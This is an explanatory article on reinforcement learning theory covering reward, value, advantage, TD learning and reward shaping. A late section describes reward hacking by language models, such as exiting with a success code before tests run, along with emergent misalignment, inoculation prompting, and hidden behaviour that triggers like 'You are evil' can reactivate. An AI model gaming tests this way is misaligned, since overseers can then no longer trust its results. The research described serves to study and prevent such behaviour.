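# Immediate reward as a learning signal and as a message about long-run value in reinforcement learning

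## Reward, return, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving a number, called the immediate reward, after each one. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and to train language models on human judgements. In the standard theory, the reward defines the task, and the learner's only aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

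People also send such numbers for other purposes. A designer may add a small bonus to guide a slow learner. A person watching a robot may press a button to mean "that was the right move", which is a judgement about what the move will lead to rather than a reward for the move itself. A learner that mistakes one kind of signal for another can end up with the wrong behaviour. The terms reward, return, value and advantage are used to tell these signals apart.

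### States, actions and policies

Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their widely used textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) build this model from states, actions and rewards. At each time step the learner observes a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a reward and a new state, giving the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. States and actions can be long lists of numbers, but the reward is always a single number. For a robot arm that picks up and places objects, the states might be joint angles and velocities, the actions motor voltages, and the reward +1 for each object placed.

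"Markov" means that the state contains all the information about the past that is relevant to the future. The probability of the next state s′ and reward r, written p(s′, r | s, a), therefore depends only on the current state s and action a. The learner chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Anything the learner cannot change at will counts as part of the environment. Sutton and Barto include the computation of the reward in the environment, even when it happens inside a robot's body, because the reward defines the learner's task.

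Some tasks fall into episodes, such as games or trips through a maze. Each episode ends in a terminal state, and the next one starts afresh. Other tasks, such as running a chemical process, go on without limit, and Sutton and Barto call these continuing tasks.

### Return and discounting

The return is the sum of the rewards from a step onward, usually with less weight on later rewards. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay:

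Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

In an episodic task, every reward after the terminal state counts as 0, so the sum of rewards stops growing there. In a continuing task, an undiscounted sum can grow without bound. A discount factor γ below 1 keeps it finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

The discount factor also changes which behaviour is best. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a learner repeatedly chooses between two loops. The left loop gives a reward of 1 at once and 0 on the way back, and the right loop gives 0 at once and 2 on the way back. A learner with γ = 0 is myopic and goes left every time, because it compares only the immediate rewards. With γ = 0.9, always going left has a return of about 5.3 and always going right about 9.5, so the learner should go right. At γ = 0.5, the two returns are equal.

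Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the more practical example of a drone that serves as a flying base station for phone users. Hovering over a dense crowd earns a high immediate reward, but if the battery is low, flying off to recharge may bring a higher return, because a drone that runs out of power fails its mission.

### Value and advantage

A learner finds out the return of a run only when the run is over, and luck may have played a part in it. To choose well it needs an expectation in advance. The state value Vπ(s) is the return that the learner can expect from state s if it follows policy π from there on. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the return that it can expect if it first takes action a and follows π afterwards. With E for the expected value under π:

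Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

The advantage is the difference between them:

Advπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with chess. V is the value of a position for a player with fixed habits. Q is the value of making one particular move from that position and then returning to those habits. The advantage is how much better that move is than the player's usual choice there. The average advantage of a policy's own actions, weighted by how often it takes them, is exactly zero.

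A state's value can be higher or lower than the immediate reward received there. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a five-by-five grid in which bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Any move out of one special square gives a reward of 10 but puts the learner where it is likely to hit the edge. Any move out of another gives 5 and leads somewhere safer. For a learner that moves at random with γ = 0.9, the first square has a value of 8.8, less than its immediate reward, and the second has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward. Under the best policy, the first square's value rises to 24.4 with the same rewards, because the learner goes straight back for another 10.

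Values of neighbouring states constrain one another. A return is the next reward plus the discounted return after it, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. The value of a state is therefore the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the state that follows. This is the Bellman equation:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γVπ(s′)]

The inner sum runs over every possible next state and reward. For the best policy, whose values carry a star, the average over actions becomes a maximum:

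V*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV*(s′)]

The expression inside the maximum is Q*(s, a). Since V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions in state s, the optimal advantage Q* − V* is 0 for a best action and negative for every other action.

### A corridor with one reward

Three states, A, B and C, lie in a row before a goal G. The learner can move left or right. Moving left from A leaves it at A. Entering G gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other move gives a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

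The only reward is to the right and is discounted for delay, so the best policy always moves right. We can compute the values with the Bellman equation, working back from the goal. Moving right from C gives a reward of 10 and no reward follows, so V*(C) = 10. Moving right from B gives no reward and leads to C, so V*(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Similarly, V*(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

The action value of a move left is calculated as if the learner acts optimally after that one mistake. Moving left from C leads to B, so its action value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 1.9 below V*(C). Moving left from B leads to A, so its action value is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which is 1.71 below V*(B). Moving left from A leaves the learner at A, so its action value is also 7.29, which is 0.81 below V*(A).

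| State and action | Immediate reward | Q* | V* of the state | Optimal advantage | Advantage over coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | +0.43 |
| A, left | 0 | 7.29 | 8.1 | −0.81 | −0.43 |
| B, right | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | +1.38 |
| B, left | 0 | 7.29 | 9 | −1.71 | −1.38 |
| C, right | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | +2.64 |
| C, left | 0 | 8.1 | 10 | −1.9 | −2.64 |

Two of the three correct moves earn a reward of 0, the same as all three mistakes. A myopic learner that knew every reward in the corridor would still have no reason to go right until it reached C. If it tossed a coin wherever the rewards tied, it would take seven steps on average to get from A to the goal, compared with a minimum of three.

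Q* and the optimal advantage both assign different numbers to the actions right and left in every state. A learner that has either set of numbers can behave optimally in the long run by picking the action with the largest number in its current state, as a myopic learner does, because the numbers already account for future rewards.

Q* and the advantage are still not interchangeable. All six action values are positive, including those of mistakes, and left at C has the same value, 8.1, as right at A. The 8.1 alone is not enough to tell whether a move was good, because that depends on what else the learner could have done in that state. The optimal advantage already includes that comparison.

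An advantage also depends on the discount factor and on the behaviour it is measured against. If γ is 1, every value in the corridor is 10 and every advantage is 0, because reaching the goal a step later doesn't reduce the return. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an exercise about a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and shows no improvement.

The last column of the table gives each move's advantage under a policy that tosses a coin at every step, for which A, B and C have values of about 4.29, 5.24 and 7.36. Moving right at B has an advantage of +1.38 under this policy, but 0 under the best policy. As a learner improves from coin-tossing to perfect play, the advantage of this correct move under the learner's current policy therefore starts at +1.38 and ends at 0.

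### How rewards train an estimate of value

Working back from the goal requires knowing the rules of the corridor. A learner usually does not know them and has to estimate values from experience. One way, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the episode ends and move each estimate towards the return that followed. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. In the form that *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a later chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, presents first, the learner keeps an estimate V(s) for each state. After each step it compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached. The gap is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

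δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

The learner then moves the old estimate a fraction α, the step size, of the way across the gap:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + αδₜ

The chapter's example is a drive home, with minutes as rewards and no discounting. When the driver leaves the highway, he expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, he is stuck behind a truck and expects to need ten more. The TD error is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes, and he can immediately correct his estimate for the highway exit. With the Monte Carlo method, he would have to wait until he got home to correct it, using the 23 minutes the trip actually took from the exit.

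In the corridor, suppose all estimates start at 0, α = 1, and the learner walks straight from A to G three times. On the first trip the TD errors are 0, 0 and 10, so V(C) becomes 10. On the second trip the reward for the step from B to C is still 0, but the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so V(B) becomes 9. On the third trip V(A) becomes 8.1. The reward on the last step has now given each state a correct value, even though the earlier steps had rewards of 0. When outcomes vary by chance, α must be smaller so that a single lucky run does not overwrite the estimate.

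The TD error has another use. If V is accurate for the current policy, then the average of r + γV(s′) after an action is that action's Q, and so the average TD error is its advantage. With the correct optimal values in place, a step left from C gives 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9, the figure in the table. The environment paid 0 for that mistake, as it does for most correct moves, and the learned values turned the 0 into an immediate penalty. (The part γV(s′) − V(s) has the same form as the term that designers add to a reward in potential-based shaping, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged.)

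All this depends on V being right. At the start of training, when every estimate is 0, the TD errors for left and right at B are both 0, and the learner learns nothing from them. One remedy is to look more than one step ahead. If the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the discounted TD errors from a step onward add up to the return from that step minus V of the state at that step. For example, a learner that starts at C, goes left to B by mistake and then right twice has TD errors of −1.9, 0 and 0 under the optimal values. Their discounted sum is −1.9, the difference between its return of 8.1 and the 10 that was possible.

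Schulman and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, made this sum of TD errors adjustable. Their estimator multiplies each later TD error by γλ once per step, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, the estimate is the single TD error, which has little noise but carries over any error in V. At λ = 1, it is the full observed return minus V. For a complete episode, this uses no value estimates for later states, but it includes all the randomness of the run. Values in between trade bias against noise. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) repeats the warning that the estimate can be biased when V is approximate.

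### What a single number can mean

Suppose the learner is at B, moves right, and receives the number 9 from an outside source, perhaps a program or a person. Its current estimate for C is 10, which is correct. How it should use the 9 depends on which quantity the 9 represents.

If the 9 is a reward, the learner has to add its discounted estimate of later rewards, so its target at B is 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. If the 9 is an action value, it already includes the later rewards, so the learner should move its estimate of Q(B, right) towards 9 without adding anything. In this corridor, 9 is the correct value of Q*(B, right), so a learner that treated it as a reward would count the prize at the goal twice.

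If the 9 is an advantage, moving right at B was 9 better than what the learner usually does there. The learner should use this number to update its policy, because it doesn't estimate how much reward will follow. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly, would make moving right at B more likely by an amount proportional to 9. A negative advantage would make it less likely.

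The number 0 is easier to misread. It is a correct and unremarkable reward for moving right at B, but as an optimal advantage it is the highest possible number. As an action value, it would mean that the learner can expect a total reward of zero from here on. That is false in this corridor, and a learner that believed it would turn away from the goal.

The number the learner receives may also be only evidence about reward, return, value or advantage. For example, a person who presses a "good" button has not calculated any of these quantities. The learner then needs a model of how that person chooses when to press. The model gives the probability of the press under each hypothesis about the rewards or values, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to update its belief. It plans with that belief instead of adding up the presses as rewards.

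Such evidence may fit many different rewards. Praise for moving right at B is consistent with a prize of 10 at the goal, a prize of 100, or a trainer who just likes to see the robot go right. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the extreme case for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour: every policy is optimal if the reward is 0 everywhere, so behaviour alone can never rule that reward out.

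Researchers have built learners that interpret the same human signal differently. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes two such algorithms. TAMER treats a trainer's feedback as roughly the action value under the policy the trainer has in mind, while COACH treats it as the action's advantage over the learner's current policy. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) tested such algorithms on synthetic feedback whose meaning they controlled. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), whether an algorithm converged depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind it assumed.

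## Deciding what an immediate reward is for

A learner cannot tell from the number 9 alone whether it has received a reward, a value or an advantage. Whoever sends the number has to decide that, and a designer does so when writing the reward function, the rule that produces the number at each step. The reward can be the objective itself, an aid that helps a particular learner towards an objective the designer measures separately, or evidence about an objective the learner is uncertain of.

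### Reward as the objective

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what the learner should achieve, not how it should achieve it. They argue that a chess program should get a reward only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them and still lose.

The program that mastered Go had a reward of this kind. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step (Mathewson, 2024, *The Reward Problem*). This reward did not include its designers' opinions about good play, so the program could find moves that they would not have thought of. A fixed reward outside the learner also makes comparisons fair, since designers can rank any two programs by the same score. The designers still had to pick a version of the rules that a computer can score, because the usual rules of Go leave the winner unclear in a few cases.

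Mathewson's account of a racing program from Sony AI shows the danger of rewarding a substitute for the real goal. The designers rewarded the program for progress around the track. The program learned to follow fast opponents and collect the progress reward without risking a collision, so the designers had to add a reward for overtaking.

Sutton's reward hypothesis makes a much stronger claim for reward as the objective, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. For example, someone may prefer a certain delivery at noon to a coin toss between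 a delivery at ten o'clock and none at all. They prove that a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A preference, or indifference, between any two prospects | A judge's goal, if the judge cannot compare justice with mercy |
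| Transitivity | No cycles | Tea over coffee, coffee over water, water over tea |
| Independence | The same preference after mixing both prospects with a third one in the same proportion | The most deliveries, with an average change in battery charge of at least zero |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B | No chance of a death, however large the gain |
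| Temporal γ-indifference | The same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Always move in the same direction |

The first four conditions come from economics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences meet them exactly when there is a utility function u that gives each history a number so that preferred gambles have higher expected utility. A designer could use the change in u at each step as the reward, and the rewards would add up to the utility of the whole history. However, each reward could then depend on the whole history so far, and a learner with limited memory might be unable to compute it.

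The fifth condition removes this dependence on the past. For a step t and two histories A and B, it amounts to:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

The utility of a history then follows the rule u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). This has the same form as the return, except that the discount can differ between steps. Since γ(t) is never negative, putting the same opening step before two continuations can shrink the gap between their utilities but cannot reverse their order.

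If the goal is "always move in the same direction", which step is better depends on the previous step. A step left is better than a step up if the learner has just moved left, but worse if it has just moved up. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that if the state is only the learner's position in a grid, no Markov reward can make the four one-direction policies better than every other policy.

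Their smaller example, with two states and two actions, shows why. A learner walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red door and a blue door, and has to use a different colour in each room. The two acceptable policies are red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse. If the first policy is optimal, both of its choices have an optimal advantage of 0. If the second policy is optimal too, the other two choices also have an optimal advantage of 0. Every choice is then a best action, so the learner can use red in both rooms without losing any reward.

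The designer can fix this by putting more into the state. If the state includes the colour of the last door, a penalty for using the same colour twice expresses the task. Sometimes relaxing the demand is enough. Suppose the designer accepts every policy except choosing blue in both rooms. No reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse, but a slightly smaller reward for blue than for red makes all three better than the fourth.

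Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm for checking whether any reward can express a given task. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses linear programming to find a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and better than these neighbours, or to determine that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, drawing 200 tasks for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no such reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random tasks are a harsh test because people rarely want such arbitrary sets of policies.

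A designer also has to know which environment the learner will work in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits all of them.

Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward even if the state is enlarged. For example, a delivery robot has three routes. Route X makes one delivery and leaves the battery unchanged. Route Y makes two deliveries and uses one unit of charge. Route Z makes no deliveries and gains one unit. The designer wants as many deliveries as possible on average, provided that the battery does not lose charge on average. X is better than Y because only X meets this limit. But if a coin toss sends the robot down Z half of the time, X mixed with Z averages half a delivery, while Y mixed with Z averages one delivery and no longer loses charge on average. Mixing both routes with Z has made Y the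 better choice, which violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues demonstrate the same kind of reversal and conclude that goals with such limits don't always count as goals in their sense. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including sets that a single reward cannot. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra power comes from giving up at least one of the conditions. Whether that is a drawback depends on how much one trusts the conditions. A limit on average battery use seems sensible, and an engineer could reasonably keep it and drop the independence condition.

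Dislike of risk is easier to handle. Suppose a learner first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the designer strongly dislikes variation in the total, the learner should choose the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. A reward for the latest step alone cannot produce this behaviour, but it can if the state includes the first payment.

### Reward as an aid to a limited learner

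All these results are about whether a suitable reward exists, but a learner may still be unable to learn from it in a reasonable time. When OpenAI trained a team of programs to play the video game Dota 2, it rewarded them with a weighted mix of signals from the game that its experts thought would lead to winning. According to Mathewson, OpenAI also tried a reward based only on winning and losing. Training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle.

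In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues find the same separation between objective and reward in animals. Evolution selects for reproductive success, yet animals find many other things rewarding. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution made exploration rewarding because exploring helped animals survive and reproduce.

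They turn this idea into the optimal reward problem. The designer has an objective, which plays the part of reproductive success, and a particular learner with its own algorithm and limits. For each candidate reward function, the designer lets the learner learn from it and scores the resulting behaviour on the objective. The optimal reward function R* is the one with the highest expected score:

R* = argmax over R of E[objective return of the learner when it learns from R]

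The objective itself is one of the candidates, so the best reward can never score lower than the objective used as a reward. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) reports a simulation in which the best reward scores much higher. A bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. There is always one worm at the far end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The objective is the average number of worms eaten per step.

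In the first experiment the bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. The longest look-ahead it ever needs is eight steps. If the worm is further away than it can plan, every action looks equally good and it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore tried rewards that add a bonus for actions the bird has not taken recently:

reward = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

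Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The bonus is 0 for an action it took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago, so the bird searches the corridors systematically. With the best weights, birds with a short planning depth ate more worms than birds whose reward was the objective. In some cases they did as well as birds that could plan two steps further ahead.

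The second experiment limits what the bird can see. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it notices the worm only when standing on it, and its state does not include which places it has already searched.

| Learner | Weight on eating (β₁) | Weight on recency (β₂) | Worms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| Objective as reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 |
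| Keeps track of where the worm could be | – | – | 0.1153 |

The bird whose reward was the objective did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because it relied on a wrong model of the world and stopped searching. When most of the reward's weight was on the recency bonus, the same bird ate about 12 times as many worms as the random one, and about 65% as many as a bird with a proper memory.

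The gain disappears when the learner has no limits. In the first experiment, a bird that planned eight steps ahead already behaved optimally with the objective as its reward, so no other reward could improve its score. More generally, an unlimited learner with the objective as its reward finds the behaviour with the highest expected objective return, so a different reward can lead only to equally good or worse behaviour. The bonus also did nothing for a bird with a planning depth of zero, because that bird never used its reward.

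Sorg and colleagues found the best weights by simulating many candidates, which requires a simulator and an objective that the designer can measure. These weights also suit only the learner used in the simulations. If the designer later gave the second bird a better memory, a reward mostly for novelty could draw it away from the worms. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell describe a well-known failure of this sort, in which learners with a bonus for novelty become fixated on random noise on a television screen.

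### Reward as evidence about the objective

So far the designer has known the objective and only had to choose a reward for it. In practice a reward function may contain mistakes, and a sensor or a person may report the wrong number. A designer can allow for these errors by building a learner that treats the reward as evidence.

On a constitutive reading, receiving a high reward is what makes an outcome good for the learner. On an evidential reading, the outcome has a hidden value θ, and the reward r is an observation of it, for example r = θ + ε, with random error ε. Suppose the learner's initial belief about θ and the distribution of ε are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner receives a reward of 2. On the constitutive reading, it has gained 2. On the evidential reading, its best estimate of θ is now 1, and further rewards averaging 2 would move the estimate closer to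 2.

If the errors average out to zero, the difference between the two readings hardly matters in the long run, because the average reward approaches θ and both learners end up preferring the same actions. The difference matters when the learner can influence the signal. Suppose it can set its own meter to show 100. This is an excellent action for the constitutive learner. An evidential learner with a correct model of the meter has no reason to do it, because the 100 would carry no information about θ.

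Uncertainty about θ also gives the evidential learner a reason to be careful with actions that it cannot undo. If it demolishes a building because the reward so far favours demolition, it cannot act on later evidence that the building was worth keeping. The constitutive learner has no uncertainty about whether its rewards are the right ones, so it lacks this reason for caution.

One can object that a reward function is just a piece of code, and that the algorithm determines what happens to its output, however anyone interprets it. This is correct for temporal-difference learning and other standard methods, which are constitutive in this sense. Temporal-difference learning, for example, updates its estimates in the same way even if the designer considers the reward "evidence".

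Treating reward as evidence requires a program that updates its beliefs about a hidden value, and researchers have built such programs. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot and a person share an objective that only the person knows, and the robot learns about it from the person's actions. Inverse reward design treats the designer's written reward as evidence of the designer's intent, and some methods treat a trainer's praise as communication.

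These programs work only as well as their models of where the signal comes from. A learner whose model rules out meter failure will value a false reading of 100 as highly as a constitutive learner would. In a game such as Go, the score is exactly what the designer wants, so treating it as evidence of a hidden objective would add work and uncertainty for no benefit.

### What a trained system learns to pursue

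A designer usually cares about how a system behaves after training, when it may not receive any rewards. By then, the training rewards matter only through how they changed the system. Researchers disagree about whether the trained system is likely to pursue reward.

One side points to how training works. A policy-gradient method makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. This update doesn't require the policy to represent the reward, let alone aim for it. In the corridor from the previous section, a learner with enough training always moves right. It might have learned to seek reward, to reach the goal or to go right, and all three earn the same return in that corridor. If the designer moved the goal to the left end and switched off learning, a policy that had learned to go right would still move right, away from the goal.

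Singh and colleagues take a related distinction, between rewards and reward signals, from the neuroscientist Schultz. Rewards are objects or events, such as food, that make an animal come back for more. Neurons in the animal's brain produce reward signals, which correspond to what reinforcement learning calls rewards. The animal can learn from the signal and come to want the food.

The other side points to what training selects for. If a learner tries every action in every state often enough, most standard algorithms converge on the behaviour with the highest expected return, regardless of how the policy represents it. If cheating on a test brings a higher return than doing the work, enough training will produce cheating. A system that understands how its scores come about can also work out what will score well in each new task, and that strategy earns a high return in every training environment.

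These two arguments are about different amounts of training. Addictive drugs show how both can apply to the same learner. A person who has never taken a drug may avoid it because they expect it to ruin their life, even though taking it would set off a strong reward signal in their brain. If they do take it, the signal changes what they want, and they may no longer want to avoid the drug.

Some writers on AI safety use "under-sculpting" to mean too little of this updating, which leaves a system with aims it picked up early in training, some by accident. They use "over-sculpting" to mean too much, which makes the system's aims fit the reward function closely, including the function's mistakes. The right amount of training therefore depends on how much the designer trusts the reward. More training is safe when the reward is for winning at Go, but when it is for passing a coding test with a loophole,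 more training can lead the system to find the loophole.

### The same reward under different instructions

Designers can test what a language model learns from its rewards by keeping the reward fixed and changing the instructions. Much of this work concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task. For example, a model can make its program exit with a success signal before the tests can find an error.

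MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. They gave models coding problems with three known loopholes, described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. Passing the tests counted four times as much towards the reward as using the right format. All four models learned to hack under most training settings. In one of the worst runs, a model gave misaligned responses in 27% of trials on a test about framing a colleague. However, the spread of bad behaviour varied a lot between models and tests.

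Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this spread by asking for the bad behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards. The idea is that a model which hacks because it was asked to is following an instruction, so the reward strengthens hacking on request rather than hacking in general. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of such a request, which tells the model that one purpose of the training run is to find weak points in the tests, asks it to exploit any it finds, and calls this "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". The paper also reports that fine-tuning on artificial documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

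The method first appeared in *Inoculation Prompting*, where Wichers and colleagues (2025) used no rewards and instead trained models to imitate example answers, some of which contained the unwanted behaviour. For instance, they trained a model on code that worked only on the provided test case, with a prompt that asked for such code. They suggested testing the method with reinforcement learning but did not do so themselves.

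The clearest result with rewards comes from *Countdown-Code* (2026), which trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on arithmetic puzzles with a loophole in the checking program. When an instruction pointed to the loophole, both models exploited it nearly 100% of the time during training. When the researchers removed the instruction, the models almost stopped exploiting it. If they had learned to get the highest score by any means, they should have continued, because the loophole was still the easiest way to a high score.

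Other experiments have been less encouraging. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-7B six times with the same reward but different instructions. Some versions asked for or allowed hacking, others forbade it or called it misaligned, and the rest were neutral or added nothing. The model learned to hack in all six runs, soonest when asked to and latest when asked not to. They report that the most misalignment on two of their tests occurred "with inoculation prompts", but they use that name for all six versions, so it is hard to tell which instructions helped. They describe their results as less clear than Anthropic's. They also ran each version only once, and later found that their training setting tends to reduce misalignment.

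*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also tested an instruction in favour of hacking during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The instruction reduced hacking only partly and inconsistently, and the model lost most of the accuracy it would have gained from training. With its default instructions, or with instructions against hacking, the model was less accurate than before training. A designer who uses this method therefore has to measure both whether the model still cheats and whether it has learned the task.

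There is also some doubt about why the method works when it does. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work that attributes part of the effect to the use of any fixed instruction during training. A model may associate what it learns with that instruction, whatever the wording, and show less of the learned behavior when the instruction is gone. But the paper also cites a finding that meaningless instructions did not work very well, which suggests that the meaning matters too.

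The unwanted behaviour remains in the model either way. In a second 2025 paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with an instruction that described the model as malicious and evil. The model behaved well under ordinary instructions. It behaved badly again when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told that it writes insecure code, or even "You write secure code".

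This is a practical problem because any user can type such a sentence. Africa and Holmes tried to solve it with a label that users cannot type. They added a new token, a unit of text like a word, to the model's vocabulary, trained the model to associate it with the bad behaviour, and removed the token before release. In one test they fine-tuned a Qwen model on reckless advice about extreme sports. When they trained with an ordinary English label, typing that label produced misaligned answers 32% of the time. When they trained with the new token, typing the English label produced them 0.1% of the time. The new token also worked on examples of reward hacking, but not on flattery or harassment. Their tests of the model's internal activity indicate that the method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it, and on two of the three models an attacker with access to the weights could bring part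 of it back.

Companies already use inoculation prompting despite these limits. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

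## Rewarding progress without changing the best behaviour

A learner whose only reward is at the goal has nothing to learn from until it gets there by chance. If it chooses its direction by coin toss at every step, it needs 12 steps on average to get from A to the goal of the three-state corridor, and would need 10,100 in a corridor of 100 states. Designers therefore often add a bonus for progress, so that the learner finds out much sooner whether it is going the right way. Researchers call this reward shaping.

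### How a progress bonus goes wrong

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it gained reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

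Such a circle is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of steps that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward, so the learner can repeat it indefinitely. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example without discounting. Every step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1, so a learner that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

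Not every positive reward cycle is a mistake. In a continuing task, going round a profitable loop forever may be exactly what the designer wants. The trouble starts when a bonus creates a cycle that the task objective does not contain. (A person who praises every step forward and ignores the steps back can create one too.)

With discounting, an endless cycle has a finite return, so a small bonus may do no harm. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a reward of 1 for every move right. With γ = 0.9, a learner at B that shuttles between B and C forever has a return of about 5.3, compared with 10.9 for going straight to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about 50 and 11.9, so the best behaviour is never to finish. Whether a bonus is small enough therefore depends on the discount factor, the size of the goal reward and the loops possible in the environment.

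### The shaping theorem

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by charging for every step back. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that is meant to be higher in better states, and adds this bonus to the reward for a step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4. Going forward and back earns −2 in total, the same as without any bonus.

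Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer picks. The proof is short. Take any run that starts in state s₀ and reaches state s_T after T steps. Its discounted bonuses add up to:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The bonus for the step into s₁ contains +γΦ(s₁). The bonus for the next step, discounted once, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two terms cancel. The same happens at every intermediate state, so the discounted bonuses form a telescoping sum in which only the terms for the run's first and last states remain.

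If the run ends in a terminal state where Φ is 0, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears. If the run never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards 0 and the term disappears as well, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In both cases:

return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀)

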